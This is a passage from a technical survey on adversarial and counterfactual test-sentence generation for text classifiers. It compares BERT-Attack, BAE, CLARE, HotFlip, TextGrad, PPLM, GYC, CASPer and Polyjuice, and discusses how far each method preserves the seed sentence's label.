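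Three adversarial attacks from 2020 choose the position automatically: BERT-ATTACK (Li, Ma and colleagues), BAE (Garg and Ramakrishnan) and CLARE (Li, Zhang and colleagues, *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*). Like TextFooler, all three use the output probabilities or scores of the model under test and stop at the first sentence that changes that model's answer.

The table compares their settings. Its last row gives the required similarity to the seed, measured with the Universal Sentence Encoder as in TextFooler. The values for BERT-Attack and BAE are for their versions in the TextAttack library and come from *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021). CLARE's value comes from *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2022).

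| | BERT-Attack | BAE | CLARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits | replace | replace, insert | replace, insert, merge |
| First position to change | where masking the word most lowers the correct label's score | where deleting the word most lowers the correct label's probability | where the finished edit most lowers the correct label's probability |
| Candidates | BERT's top 48 | BERT's top 50 | all RoBERTa tokens with probability above 0.005 |
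| Word filters | very common words; antonyms in sentiment tasks | the same, and other parts of speech when replacing | merges noun phrases only |
| Sentence similarity | at least 0.2 | 0.8 in the paper, 0.936 in TextAttack | above 0.7 |

BERT-Attack uses a mask only to rank the words. To find replacements, it gives BERT the complete sentence and uses the model's predictions at the chosen position. Li, Ma and colleagues explain that if "cat" is masked in "I like the cat", "dog" is just as good a guess, so leaving the word visible should favour candidates closer to it. The method is also quick because one run of BERT supplies candidates for every position. BERT-Attack took 16.0 seconds per film review, against 42.4 for TextFooler.

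Leaving the word visible helps only a little. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) took words that TextFooler had replaced in news articles and looked up BERT's top 30 candidates for each. With the word masked, an average of 0.08 of the 30 were WordNet synonyms in the right sense. With the word visible, the figure was 0.14, or about one candidate in 214. The number of antonyms rose as well, from 0.06 to 0.09. (Chiang and Lee say that BERT-Attack masks the word and BAE leaves it visible, which is the wrong way round.)

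Ranking words by importance makes the attack much stronger. On the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, changing the most important words first cut BERT's accuracy from 85.1% to 7.9%, while changing words in random order cut it only to 20.2%. But the ranking also makes the program start with the words the correct label depends on. In the running example it would choose "disappointed" first, and without an antonym filter the chance of reversing the complaint would rise from the random baseline's 16% to 79%.

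BAE masks the important word, or inserts a mask to its left or right. In one example, replacements changed "Our server was great and we had perfect service" to "Our server was decent and we had outstanding service". On 100 Yelp sentences, BERT's accuracy fell from 95% to 31% with replacements alone, to 25% with insertions alone, and to 12% when BAE could replace a word and then insert another beside it. Insertions also scored higher than replacements on sentence similarity (0.936 against 0.856), because they keep every original word. But high similarity is weak evidence that the label still holds, since inserting a single "not" can reverse it.

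The similarity threshold can affect an attack's success rate as much as the algorithm does. Hauser and colleagues ran BERT-Attack and BAE on Yelp reviews. BERT-Attack had a success rate of 93.47% with a threshold of 0.2, and BAE had a success rate of 31.50% with a threshold of 0.936. The methods are otherwise much alike, so BAE's stricter threshold probably accounts for most of the gap.

CLARE tries three masks at each position: one over the word, one after it, and one over the word and its neighbour together. From a news story about the government's "cybersecurity chief", these produce "security chief", "cybersecurity defense chief" and "administrator". For each mask, the candidates are

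Z = { z : p(z | x̃) > 0.005 and sim(x, x̃_z) > 0.7 }

where x̃_z is the sentence with z in the gap. Since the probabilities add up to 1, at most 199 tokens can meet the first condition. CLARE picks the token in Z that most lowers the probability of the correct label, keeps the best of the three edits at each position, and applies the edits in order of their effect until the classifier changes its answer.

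Using news articles, Li, Zhang and colleagues removed each condition in turn to measure its effect. Without the similarity condition, the success rate rose from 79.1% to 82.4%. Without the probability condition, it rose to 95.7%, but new grammar errors increased from 0.17 to 0.71 per text, and perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model, increased from 86.0 to 162.8. The probability condition therefore accounts for most of CLARE's fluency, but it considerably reduces the number of failures found.

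Some of those failures are genuine. One Yelp reviewer wrote that a restaurant's pho broth "is actually flavorful and doesn't just taste like hot water" and that the order came out "fast". CLARE inserted "bland" after "taste" and changed "fast" to "awfully fast". The classifier's label switched to negative, although the review is still plainly favourable. In another case, an encyclopedia entry about a clothing shop called Yellow Rat Bastard had the label "company". CLARE changed the name to "Yellow Rat Bastard Mall", and the classifier's label changed to "building". A reader might well agree with the new label, in which case the failure would be a false alarm.

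All three attacks search greedily. Liu and colleagues kept CLARE's edits and thresholds but followed several partly changed sentences at once, which raised the success rate by up to 19.5%. Their method searches the same set of candidates more thoroughly for failures, so it doesn't make those candidates more valid.

### Word pieces and several masks at once

A mask stands for one token, but BERT splits rare words into several. If "dissatisfied" took two tokens, a single mask couldn't produce it, however well it suited the sentence. BERT can also fill a mask with a fragment that isn't a word. Chiang and Lee removed such fragments before counting candidates.

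To replace a word split into t tokens, BERT-Attack takes the top K predictions for each token, forms all Kᵗ combinations, and keeps the K with the lowest perplexity. With K = 48 and three tokens, that means scoring 110,592 combinations for one word. The procedure strengthens the attack modestly. BERT's accuracy on Yelp reviews fell to 5.1% with it and to 7.1% when the attack skipped multi-token words.

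Masking several words at once causes a different problem. The model returns separate probabilities for each mask, which don't show which choices go together. For example, if only "very disappointed" and "not happy" fit in "I am ___ ___ with the service and won't be back", each with probability 0.5, the first mask gets "very" or "not" with equal probability, and the second gets "disappointed" or "happy". If the program fills each gap independently, a quarter of its sentences contain "very happy" and another quarter "not disappointed". Half the output then contradicts the end of the sentence, even though each word was a good prediction for its own mask.

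The usual remedy, which BAE uses, is to fill one gap, put the new word into the sentence and run the model again. BERT-Attack takes all its candidates from the original sentence, and CLARE prepares the edits at each position separately, so in both methods a later change can clash with an earlier one. Both reduce this risk by changing few words, on average 4.1% of a Yelp review for BERT-Attack and 6.1% of a news article for CLARE.

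Testers sometimes want to change a sentence's meaning. To test a classifier that detects duplicate questions, Ribeiro and colleagues kept a question's first word and its names and had RoBERTa fill in the rest. "Will it be difficult to get a US Visa if Donald Trump gets elected?" became "Will the US accept Donald Trump?". The expected label was "not a duplicate", and BERT got 30.0% of these pairs wrong.

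### Does a word that fits keep the meaning?

Li, Ma and colleagues argue that BERT's substitutes should be fluent and preserve most of the meaning without the dictionaries and grammar rules of earlier methods. They reason that BERT has learned general knowledge of the language from a very large amount of text and takes the whole context into account.

Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 replacements made by PWWS, an attack that uses WordNet, and found that 75.4% were synonyms of the wrong sense of the word. A language model that uses the surrounding words can rule out many such errors.

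The argument fails because a word can fit a sentence fluently and still change its meaning. BERT is trained to predict the missing word, and a word with the opposite meaning often fits the same gap. Garg and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that BERT may propose "bad" for "good" in "the food was good". People can also confuse fitting the context with preserving the meaning. Hauser and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether replacing one word with another preserves the meaning of a sentence, and in a first trial many agreed that it does for "good" and "bad". The researchers had to add a note explaining that fitting the same context was not enough.

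Li, Ma and colleagues found that sentence similarity fell by less than 2% when they let BERT-Attack use more candidates per word, and they concluded that the candidates were all reasonable. But this similarity score barely changes when the meaning does. Chiang and Lee found that replacing words with antonyms lowered it about as much as replacing them with synonyms. Even when they put random common words in up to ten positions, the score stayed at roughly 0.80 or above.

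Chiang and Lee found that, with the word masked, an average of 28.93 of BERT's 30 candidates were neither synonyms, antonyms nor other forms of the original word. The predictions are therefore seldom paraphrases, but a test sentence can keep its label without being a paraphrase, as "The beer smelled awful" does. The low count of antonyms does not show that antonyms will be rare in sentiment tests, because it comes from news articles, where many of the important words are nouns with no opposite.

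Li, Ma and colleagues acknowledge that BERT does not distinguish antonyms from synonyms, so their method, BERT-Attack, removes antonyms in sentiment tasks. Their conclusion lists antonyms and irrelevant words among the method's remaining faults.

### Which constraint repairs which fault

The best automatic way to catch replacements that reverse a word's meaning is to check the word itself. Chiang and Lee tested how well similarity in the counter-fitted embeddings separates right-sense synonyms from other replacements, on a scale where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. It scored 0.980 against antonyms and at least 0.900 against random words, but only 0.627 against synonyms of the wrong sense and 0.433 against other forms of the same word, such as "recommends" for "recommend". A masked model's probabilities are better suited to catching these last two kinds of error, which involve context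 and grammar. The two checks therefore complement each other, which makes CheckList's combination of RoBERTa with WordNet sensible.

Such a check rejects most of the substitutions the attacks rely on. Hauser and colleagues required each new word to have a similarity of at least 0.5 to the old one in the counter-fitted embeddings. With this requirement, BERT-Attack's success rate fell from 79.43% to 20.72% on news articles and from 93.47% to 49.53% on Yelp reviews, and BAE's fell below 0.5% on both. Some of the rejected sentences were valid tests, because a news story can keep its topic when an unrelated word changes. The loss is easier to accept for sentiment, where the attacks target opinion words.

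Sentence similarity works best as a limit on the total amount of change, because the score falls as more words change. It is poor at catching a single word swapped for its opposite in an otherwise identical sentence, and at BERT-Attack's threshold of 0.2 it can reject very little. Catching broken grammar requires other checks, such as a minimum probability, which removes words that don't fit the gap, or a part-of-speech filter, which would have rejected the exclamation mark that replaced "friendly".

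Insertions are harder to check than replacements because there is no original word to compare with the new one. If the model inserts "Mall" after the name of a shop, the word fits its context well, and a synonym list can't rule it out. In such cases someone has to read the sentence and decide whether the label still holds.

### Many sentences, little variety

Masking each of the seven words of the running example in turn and keeping 50 candidates for each gives 350 test sentences. Each shares at least six words with the seed, in the same order. The fixed words also restrict the new one. Masking "happy" in "I am very happy with the service" can produce "pleased" or "annoyed", but not "I hated the service" or "The service let me down". Sampling from further down the list gives less common words, but they are less likely to fit, and the rest of the sentence stays the same.

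CLARE's insertions and merges can change a sentence's length, and enough edits could in principle turn any sentence into any other. In practice, CLARE searches for the fewest edits that change the classifier's answer. If the classifier mishandles a complaint only when it is phrased as a question or follows a concession, changing a word or two of "I am very disappointed with the service" is unlikely to reveal that fault. Later research has moved towards models that can write whole sentences. In *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) emphasize methods based on large language models.

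## Using gradients to flip words or steer a generator

The attacks described so far test each substitution by running the classifier on it, which can take hundreds of queries per text. A gradient gives a rough estimate of the effect of every possible substitution at once. Some methods use the gradient of the model under test to look for word swaps that make it fail. Others use a classifier's gradient to steer a text generator towards sentences with a chosen property.

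### How HotFlip estimates the effect of a swap

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known version of the first method. J is the classifier's loss on the seed sentence, −log p, where p is the probability of the correct label. The loss is close to 0 when the classifier is confident and correct, and it rises as p falls. For a token a at position i, e_a is the token's embedding and g_i is the gradient of J at that position, which lists how fast the loss changes as each number in the embedding changes.

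Replacing a with another token b moves the embedding by e_b − e_a. If the loss changed at a constant rate along the way, the new loss would be

J(after the swap) ≈ J(seed) + (e_b − e_a) · g_i

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. This is a first-order Taylor approximation. HotFlip chooses the position and token with the largest estimated increase.

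Ebrahimi and colleagues write the same estimate using one-hot vectors instead of embeddings. The one-hot vector x_i is all zeros except for a 1 at the token's place in the vocabulary. Swapping token a for token b changes entry a from 1 to 0 and entry b from 0 to 1, so the estimated change is ∂J/∂x_i(b) − ∂J/∂x_i(a). The two forms agree because multiplying a one-hot vector by the embedding table gives that token's embedding, so ∂J/∂x_i(b) = e_b · g_i.

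If each of the seven words in "I am very disappointed with the service" is one token, BERT's vocabulary of 30,522 allows 7 × 30,521 = 213,647 single swaps, and trying them all would take as many runs of the classifier. HotFlip instead needs one forward run to compute the loss and one backward run to compute the gradients at every position. To make several swaps, it uses a beam search, which keeps a few of the best partly changed sentences, recalculates the gradients for each and continues from there.

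The original HotFlip mainly changes single characters. In a news story about Soweto, it changed "mood" to "mooP", and the classifier's answer went from world news, with 57% confidence, to science and technology, with 95%. Attacks of this kind succeeded 98.16% of the time against an ordinarily trained classifier. Human readers' median accuracy fell only slightly, from 87.49% on unchanged stories to 85.71% on changed ones. The program accepted a flip only if the result was not a word in the vocabulary, which reduced the risk of changing the meaning. The changed stories are therefore mostly valid invariance tests, although "mooP" is an unlikely typo.

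Researchers still use the estimate for other purposes. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) applies it to a model's written reasoning to find the swaps that would most harm another model trained on that text. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) uses it to estimate how much each token contributes to a reward.

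### An example with two-dimensional embeddings

This example uses two-dimensional embeddings, though real ones have hundreds of dimensions. Suppose a classifier gives the running example a 0.95 probability of being "negative", so its loss is 0.05. The embedding of "disappointed" is (1.0, 2.0) and the gradient at that position is (0.5, −1.0). The table compares three candidates, again with invented numbers. The last column shows the actual loss from running the classifier on each new sentence, with the probability of "negative" in brackets.

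| Candidate | Embedding | Move from "disappointed" | Estimated increase | Estimated loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dissatisfied | (1.2, 1.9) | (0.2, −0.1) | 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.22 (0.80) |
| pleased | (1.4, 1.2) | (0.4, −0.8) | 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0 | 1.05 | 2.30 (0.10) |
| witty | (3.0, 0.5) | (2.0, −1.5) | 1.0 + 1.5 = 2.5 | 2.55 | 0.92 (0.40) |

HotFlip picks "witty". The swap changes the classifier's answer, since the probability of "negative" falls below one half, but "pleased" would have raised the loss much more.

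### Why long jumps mislead

The gradient describes the loss only very close to the seed. The estimate is off by 0.03 for "dissatisfied", which is 0.22 away, and by 1.63 for "witty", which is 2.5 away. If two candidates lie in the same direction, the formula always gives the farther one the larger estimated change, even though its estimate is usually less reliable. An attack on an image classifier can avoid this problem by changing each pixel very slightly, but no word is only very slightly different from "disappointed".

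One remedy is to use the estimate only to shortlist tokens. *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (2020) takes the 50 tokens with the best estimates and calculates the actual loss for each. *Single Word Change is All You Need* (2024) instead replaces the word with a mask and takes the gradient at the mask, which requires a separate run for each position.

In the example, a method that checks the actual losses would replace "witty" with "pleased". This replacement makes a stronger attack but an invalid invariance test. Estimating the loss more accurately does not make the label more likely to remain valid, and may make it less likely.

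### Why the sentences stop making sense

The formula uses only the embeddings and the classifier's gradient, so it doesn't penalize changes that make a sentence ungrammatical or alter its meaning. Such a search can be expected to produce sentences like "I am very witty with the service", the adversarial example that Madaan and colleagues made from the seed. The same attack turned "1st time burnt pizza was horrible" into "personable time burnt pizza was horrible", which is still clearly negative but which no customer would write.

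Madaan and colleagues attribute both sentences to a method from *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Michel, Li and colleagues, 2019), which they ran in a software library from Allen AI. That paper proposed constraints to preserve meaning, but they were probably not in use here. *AllenNLP Interpret* (2019) says that the library's word-swapping attack closely follows the original HotFlip, and "witty" is an unlikely near neighbour of "disappointed". The two sentences are therefore better evidence about unconstrained swaps than about constrained ones.

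### Constraints on meaning

Ebrahimi and colleagues recognised the problem when they moved from swapping characters to swapping words, since changing "good" to "bad" in "this was a good movie" should change the classifier's answer. They therefore required the new word to have the same part of speech as the old one and an embedding similarity to it above 0.8, and they did not replace very common words. Under these rules, they could create only 41 adversarial examples with one or two swaps, from 2% of the film-review sentences that the classifier had labelled correctly.

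Some of the 41 are good tests. For example, the program replaced "good" with "terrific" in the review "'enigma' is a good name for a movie this deliberately obtuse and unapproachable". The classifier changed its answer, but the reviewer still plainly dislikes the film.

Michel and colleagues tested three versions of the gradient attack on machine translation, with three swaps per sentence. The first could use any word as a replacement. The second could use only the ten words closest to the original in the embedding space, which also makes the gradient estimate more reliable because the replacement is nearer to the original. The third swapped letters inside a word, turning "Pourquoi" into "Puorquoi".

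The table gives their results for one French-to-English system. Both columns report chrF, a score from 0 to 100 that measures how many short runs of characters two texts share.

| Allowed swaps | Similarity of the changed French to the original | Fall in the translation's score, % |
|---|---|---|
| Any word | 74.29 | 25.59 |
| Ten nearest neighbours | 77.62 | 15.22 |
| Letters within a word | 86.62 | 23.60 |

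The neighbour constraint preserved slightly more of the original but made the attack much weaker. It also allowed bad substitutions, such as changing "Pourquoi faire cela ?" ("Why do this?") to "interrogez faire cela ?" ("interrogate do this?"). Letter swaps did best overall, but chrF is biased towards them because a misspelt word keeps most of its letters. This translation system also treats all misspellings outside its vocabulary as the same unknown word, so the gradient mainly helps choose which word to misspell.

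Michel and colleagues also found a sign that unconstrained swaps make the expected output wrong. When they trained the system only on sentences altered this way, paired with the original translations, its score on normal text fell from 55.67 to 53.39, compared with 55.60 for letter swaps. They attribute the difference to altered sentences that no longer matched their translations.

A more cautious approach uses gradients only to choose which words to change. In *Breaking BERT*, Subedi, Shah and colleagues (2025) rank the words of a tweet by gradient and then look for similar words to replace them, much as TextFooler does. Whether the new sentence is valid then depends on where the replacements come from. In their example of what can go wrong, "expensive" becomes "cheap" in a complaint about the price of clothes in small sizes.

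### TextGrad: choosing all the changes together

HotFlip's score for a swap ignores how the swap will combine with later ones. *TEXTGRAD* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) chooses positions and replacements together and penalizes poor fluency. It takes candidates from a masked language model that reads the complete sentence, as BERT-Attack does, and removes antonyms listed in WordNet. A switch z_i is 1 if the program changes position i and 0 otherwise, and a second switch u_ij is 1 if it uses candidate j there. The program may change at most one token for every four words.

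A switch with only two settings has no gradient, so TextGrad lets each switch take any value from 0 to 1 and treats that value as a probability. For instance, "disappointed" might have a 0.7 chance of being replaced and, if it is, a 0.6 chance of becoming "unhappy" and a 0.4 chance of becoming "surprised". The program draws 20 sentences using these probabilities, runs the classifier on them and averages the resulting gradients. It then adjusts the probabilities a little and repeats, usually for 20 steps. At the end it draws 20 more sentences and, among those that change the classifier's answer, keeps the one with the lowest perplexity.

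The quantity that TextGrad tries to make small has two parts:

attack term = max(0, Z_original − Z_best other)

fluency term = Σ_i z_i Σ_j u_ij [ℓ(s_ij) − ℓ(x_i)]

Z_original is the classifier's raw score for its original answer, and Z_best other is its highest score for any other label. x_i is the original word, and s_ij is its candidate replacement. ℓ is the masked model's loss for a word, which is high when the word is unlikely in its context. Once the classifier's answer changes, the attack term is zero and only fluency is left to improve.

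An earlier method, *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021), also searched over probabilities instead of single sentences. It drew replacements from the model's whole vocabulary. In Hou and colleagues' tests, it took 11.44 seconds per film-review sentence, compared with 3.65 for TextGrad.

TextGrad changed BERT's answer on 93.5% of film-review sentences, while HotFlip changed it on 56.1% using the same source of candidates. A greedy search through those candidates reached 87.8%, but its sentences had an average perplexity of 428, compared with 266 for TextGrad.

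The human results are much worse. Hou and colleagues took 100 film-review sentences on which both TextGrad and BAE had fooled the classifier, and asked four people to label the altered versions as positive or negative. The people gave the original label only 43.5% of the time for TextGrad and 39.75% for BAE. With only two labels, this means they agreed with the classifier's new label 56.5% of the time for TextGrad, so by their judgement more than half of its supposed successes were false alarms. The fluency penalty doesn't check meaning, so it can't prevent this. The sample is small and includes only sentences on which both attacks succeeded, so the rate for all of TextGrad's output may differ.

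### Access to the model's weights

Calculating these gradients requires the classifier's weights (the numbers it learned in training). The commercial sentiment products that Ribeiro and colleagues tested return an answer but not the weights, so a tester can't run HotFlip or TextGrad on them directly.

*Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* gets round this by training a local model to imitate the closed one and taking gradients from the imitation. A tester can also attack another available classifier and hope that the sentences work on the closed one. Hou and colleagues tried this with BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, a related model. TextGrad succeeded at least 93.5% of the time against the model whose gradients it used, but the same sentences succeeded only 49.7% to 64.9% of the time against a different model.

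Even these lower rates may overstate how well the method works. If a swap turns a complaint into a compliment, every good classifier should change its answer, so such invalid sentences may transfer especially well.

### Steering a generator with PPLM

The second use of gradients leaves the choice of words to a text generator. In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) steered GPT-2 with a method called PPLM. GPT-2 writes one token at a time and stores numbers computed from the words so far. Earlier words affect later ones only through these numbers. PPLM changes the stored numbers without changing GPT-2's weights.

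PPLM needs a second model that measures the wanted attribute a, such as positive sentiment. This can be a list of words or a very small classifier. By Bayes' rule,

p(y | a) ∝ p(y) × p(a | y)

so a text y is a good example of positive writing if GPT-2 finds it plausible and the attribute classifier finds it positive. Before each new token, PPLM takes 3 to 10 gradient steps on the stored numbers to increase

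log p(a | y) − λ Σ_t KL(p̃_t ‖ p_t)

The first term rewards the attribute. In the second, p_t is the original GPT-2's probabilities for the token at step t, and p̃_t is the steered version. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 when the two are identical and grows as they become more different. The weight λ sets the size of this penalty, and a value of 0.01 generally worked well.

PPLM also mixes the steered probabilities (p̃) with the original ones (p) before it picks a token, in proportion to p̃^γ × p^(1−γ), with γ between 0.8 and 0.95. Suppose steering leaves only two possible words, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, but the original GPT-2 gave them 0.01 and 0.000001. With γ = 0.9, the mixture gives them 0.78 and 0.22, which makes the implausible second word less likely.

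Dathathri and colleagues warn that steering without such safeguards soon produces unrealistic text that merely fools the attribute classifier. HotFlip has the same weakness. Even with the safeguards, asking for negative text after the prompt "The chicken" produced a passage about chickenpox and flu.

Human readers judged that 39.6% of the steered texts had the wanted sentiment, compared with 19.3% of the unsteered texts. A separately trained classifier gave higher figures, 64.4% and 52.2%, probably partly because the readers could answer "neither". When PPLM generated several texts and kept the one that its attribute classifier rated highest, the figures rose to 73.7% for the readers and 78.8% for the separate classifier. Steering also made the text less fluent. On a scale from 1 to 5, readers rated the fluency of unsteered text at 3.54, steered text at 2.79 and the best-of-several version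 at 3.29.

PPLM continues an opening but has no means of preserving the rest of a seed sentence, which a perturbation requires. When Madaan and colleagues gave a version of PPLM that uses a word list the first two words of "The beer is awful", it produced "The beer is a blend of".

### GYC: reconstruct the seed, then change it

Madaan and colleagues' own method, GYC, also steers GPT-2, but first finds changes to the stored numbers that make it reproduce the seed. Recovering all the words at once failed because the last word had the strongest gradient and the program got stuck on it. GYC therefore works from left to right, starting on the next word once GPT-2 reproduces the current one and going back if GPT-2 stops reproducing an earlier one.

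GYC then looks for further changes that increase a weighted sum of three terms:

L = λ_p L_p + λ_c L_c + λ_H L_H

The reconstruction term, L_p, is the log-probability of the seed, so it keeps the output close to the seed. The condition term, L_c, rewards the wanted property. L_H is the entropy of the generator's word choices, which is high when the generator spreads probability over many words. This term encourages diversity and stops the output from collapsing back into the seed. During reconstruction, λ_p is 1 and the other weights are zero. Afterwards, λ_p drops to 0.02 and the other weights become nonzero.

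The condition term has two versions. If the program can calculate gradients through the classifier that measures the property, it uses them directly. If the classifier accepts only finished text, GYC uses REINFORCE, a technique from reinforcement learning. It draws K sentences, gives each a reward r_k, and increases

L_r = Σ_k r_k × log p(sentence k)

If a sentence that mentions a place gets a reward of 0.9 and one that doesn't gets 0.1, the first counts nine times as much. GYC still needs the generator's weights, but with REINFORCE it needs only outputs from the classifier that supplies the reward.

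The results can differ from the seed by much more than one word. "The wait staff is lazy and never asks if we need anything" became "The wait staff and volunteers are always ready to offer their assistance". But some outputs don't fit the target label. "I had a great experience here" became "I had to write about this", which is not clearly negative. GYC changed "The country is at war with terrorism" to "The country is at war with piracy at international waters" to move it from world news to science and technology, but most readers would still call the result world news.

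Madaan and colleagues acknowledge that reconstruction is expensive for longer sentences.

### CASPer: start from a model that copies

*Plug and Play Counterfactual Text Generation for Model Robustness* (Madaan, Bedathur and Saha, 2022) presents CASPer, which avoids GYC's reconstruction stage by replacing GPT-2 with BART, a model pretrained to reproduce its input text. CASPer adds a learned change to BART's last hidden layer, just before the model generates each word.

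The objective is again the log-probability of the attribute minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The printed loss has the wrong sign on the penalty and would reward moving away. The penalty preserves fluency in PPLM, and in CASPer it also preserves content, because BART without steering returns an almost exact copy of the seed. Each sample needs its own learned change, which takes about 100 gradient steps.

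CASPer can make two kinds of perturbation test, invariance and directional. To make an invariance test, Madaan, Bedathur and Saha steer the generator towards mentioning a place and keep the seed sentence's label. A favourable comment on "a wonderful little production" became one about "a wonderful little series about a BBC crew in Africa". To make a directional test, they steer towards positive sentiment and expect a positive label. One review began "I had the terrible misfortune of having to view this" and told readers to save their money. CASPer kept the opening and changed the end to "All I have to say is wow. everyone agrees." The steering classifier labelled this positive, but many readers would take it as sarcasm.

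Other methods rely less on changing a generator's internal numbers. *Harnessing the Plug-and-Play Controller by Prompting* (2024) describes GeDi, which guides a large generator with small language models trained for each class. *FitCF* (2025) includes the words that seem most important to the classifier in the prompt for a rewriting model. *iFlip* (2026) gives the rewriting model feedback on its attempts, including the classifier's confidence. Neither *FitCF* nor *iFlip* needs gradients from the rewriter, so both can work with generators whose weights are not public.

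### What each use means for the expected label

HotFlip and TextGrad search for sentences that the model under test misclassifies, using the seed's label as the expected one. Like any search for failures, they also select sentences whose true label has changed, so the seed's label most needs checking on the sentences the attack counts as successes.

PPLM, GYC and CASPer generate sentences with a chosen property. When that property is the label itself, as in sentiment steering, the target becomes the expected label, which is only as reliable as the classifier that did the steering. If PPLM's rate of 73.7% applied to 100 directional tests, a perfect classifier would appear to fail about 26.

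The steering classifier should also be separate from the model under test. If a program steers a sentence until the model labels it positive, then checks whether the same model labels it positive, the check will hardly ever find a failure. With a separate steering classifier, a failure means that the two classifiers disagree, and someone has to read the sentence to find out which is wrong.

When the chosen property is something else, such as mentioning a place, the expected label is still the seed's. The search doesn't optimise for a change in the model's answer, so unlike HotFlip it doesn't favour false alarms, but it isn't especially likely to find faults either. The main risk is that the generator drops or alters the opinion while adding the place.

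## Fine-tuned and prompted rewriters

GYC and CASPer have to work out a new steering change for every sentence they generate. Fine-tuned and prompted rewriters avoid that search.

### Training on pairs of sentences

Fine-tuning a rewriter usually requires pairs of sentences in which the second is a changed version of the first. Write x for the seed, c for a short code that names the kind of change, and y₁, y₂ and so on for the tokens of the changed sentence. Training adjusts the generator's weights to reduce

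loss = −Σ_t log p(y_t | x, c, y₁ … y_{t−1})

The loss is small when the generator gives each token of the changed sentence a high probability, given the seed, the code and the preceding tokens. Unlike a masked model with one gap to fill, a rewriter can change any part of the sentence. It learns the kinds of changes found in its training pairs, so a model trained only on paraphrases will mostly paraphrase.

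For *Polyjuice*, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-2 on 186,451 pairs of sentences, most of them from six existing datasets. One dataset contains film reviews that people edited to reverse their sentiment, another contains paraphrases, and a third contains sentences that share most of their words in a different order. The researchers added pairs of similar sentences they found in ordinary text collections. A program then compared the two sentences in each pair and assigned a control code for how they differed. If they differed in several ways, it used the code for the difference that changed the meaning most.

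The table shows how Polyjuice rewrote "A dog is embraced by the woman." under seven of its eight codes. The eighth, delete, removes a short phrase.

| Code | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| negation | add or remove a negation | A dog is not embraced by the woman. |
| quantifier | change a number or amount | Three dogs are embraced by the woman. |
| shuffle | move or swap phrases | A woman is embraced by the dog. |
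| lexical | replace one word or noun phrase | A dog is attacked by the woman. |
| resemantic | replace a short phrase | A dog is wrapped in a blanket. |
| insert | add a short phrase | A dog is embraced by the little woman. |
| restructure | change the grammatical structure | A dog is hugging the woman. |

The codes describe the form of a change but indicate little about its effect on meaning. In the last row, for example, the change makes the dog the one doing the hugging.

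A code can be combined with blanks marking where the change should go. For the seed "It is great for kids.", a training prompt contains the seed, the code for negation, the pattern "It is ___ great for ___" and the two fillings, "not" and "children". Each pair yields several prompts, with blanks that cover anything from the changed words alone to the whole sentence. GPT-2 learns to generate everything after the seed, so a user can supply as much or as little of the rest as they like. Given only a seed, the model generates the code, the blanks and the fillings.

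Some combinations of code and blanks produce nonsense, so Wu and colleagues score the seed and the new sentence with ordinary GPT-2 and discard the new sentence if its log-probability is more than 10 points lower. If these are natural logarithms, a sentence can be about 22,000 times less probable than its seed and still pass. Wu and colleagues suggest a stricter limit when nobody will read the output, though this would also remove some surprising but fluent changes.

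The output may still need tidying. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) describes using Polyjuice to change references to groups of people. The researchers deleted the marker words for blanks that remained in some sentences, and ran the generator up to five times on seeds that gave no usable result.

### How varied and fluent Polyjuice's sentences are

Wu and colleagues compared Polyjuice with three models that had no such fine-tuning, using 300 seeds and five outputs per seed. GPT-2 continued the first two words of the seed. RoBERTa and T5, a model pretrained to fill gaps with text of any length, filled up to three randomly placed blanks. Polyjuice filled the same blanks, using all its control codes.

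The first two columns of figures measure distance from the seed, in grammatical structure and in words changed. The last column is self-BLEU, which measures how many short runs of words the outputs from one seed share, so a lower score means more diverse outputs.

| Generator | Structural distance | Word distance | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 1.32 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| Polyjuice | 2.13 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
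| T5 | 3.50 | probably 0.52 (printed as "9,52") | 0.12 |
| GPT-2 | 6.35 | 0.70 | 0.18 |

Polyjuice changes the seed sentence more than RoBERTa, which mostly swaps single words, but stays closer to it than the other two models do. For "It is great for kids", T5 replaced "for kids" with "idea" or "to meet you", while Polyjuice wrote "for any audience" and "for kids yet adults can enjoy". Some of Polyjuice's variety must come from trying every control code, so a tester who wants only negations can expect less variety.

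Polyjuice's codes make the requested change more likely but don't guarantee it. For each code, the researchers took 300 prompts and checked whether any of the top three outputs contained the requested kind of change. Compared with a version of Polyjuice trained without codes, the negation code raised the success rate from 5% to 47%, and the quantifier code raised it only from 50% to 56%. Requests for a negation sometimes failed because the blank was in a place where a negation wouldn't fit, and sometimes because the model was more likely to make another change. Given "two dogs are running", for example, it tended to change "two" whatever the code.

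*Tailor* (Ross, Wu and colleagues, 2022) also builds on a pretrained text-to-text model, but its control codes come from a representation of the sentence's meaning rather than its form. A set of operations edits the codes, and the model writes a sentence to match. Users can combine simple operations into more complex ones, so they don't have to train a new model for each kind of perturbation.

To measure fluency, Wu and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether a native speaker was likely to have written each sentence. They tested three outputs for each of 100 seeds per task, across three tasks. The workers said yes for 78% of the sentences from film reviews, 76% from a duplicate-question task and 86% from an inference task, where the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another. These rates are good enough when a person will look at each sentence, but in a fully automatic test,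 roughly one sentence in five would read oddly.

### Polyjuice does not supply the label

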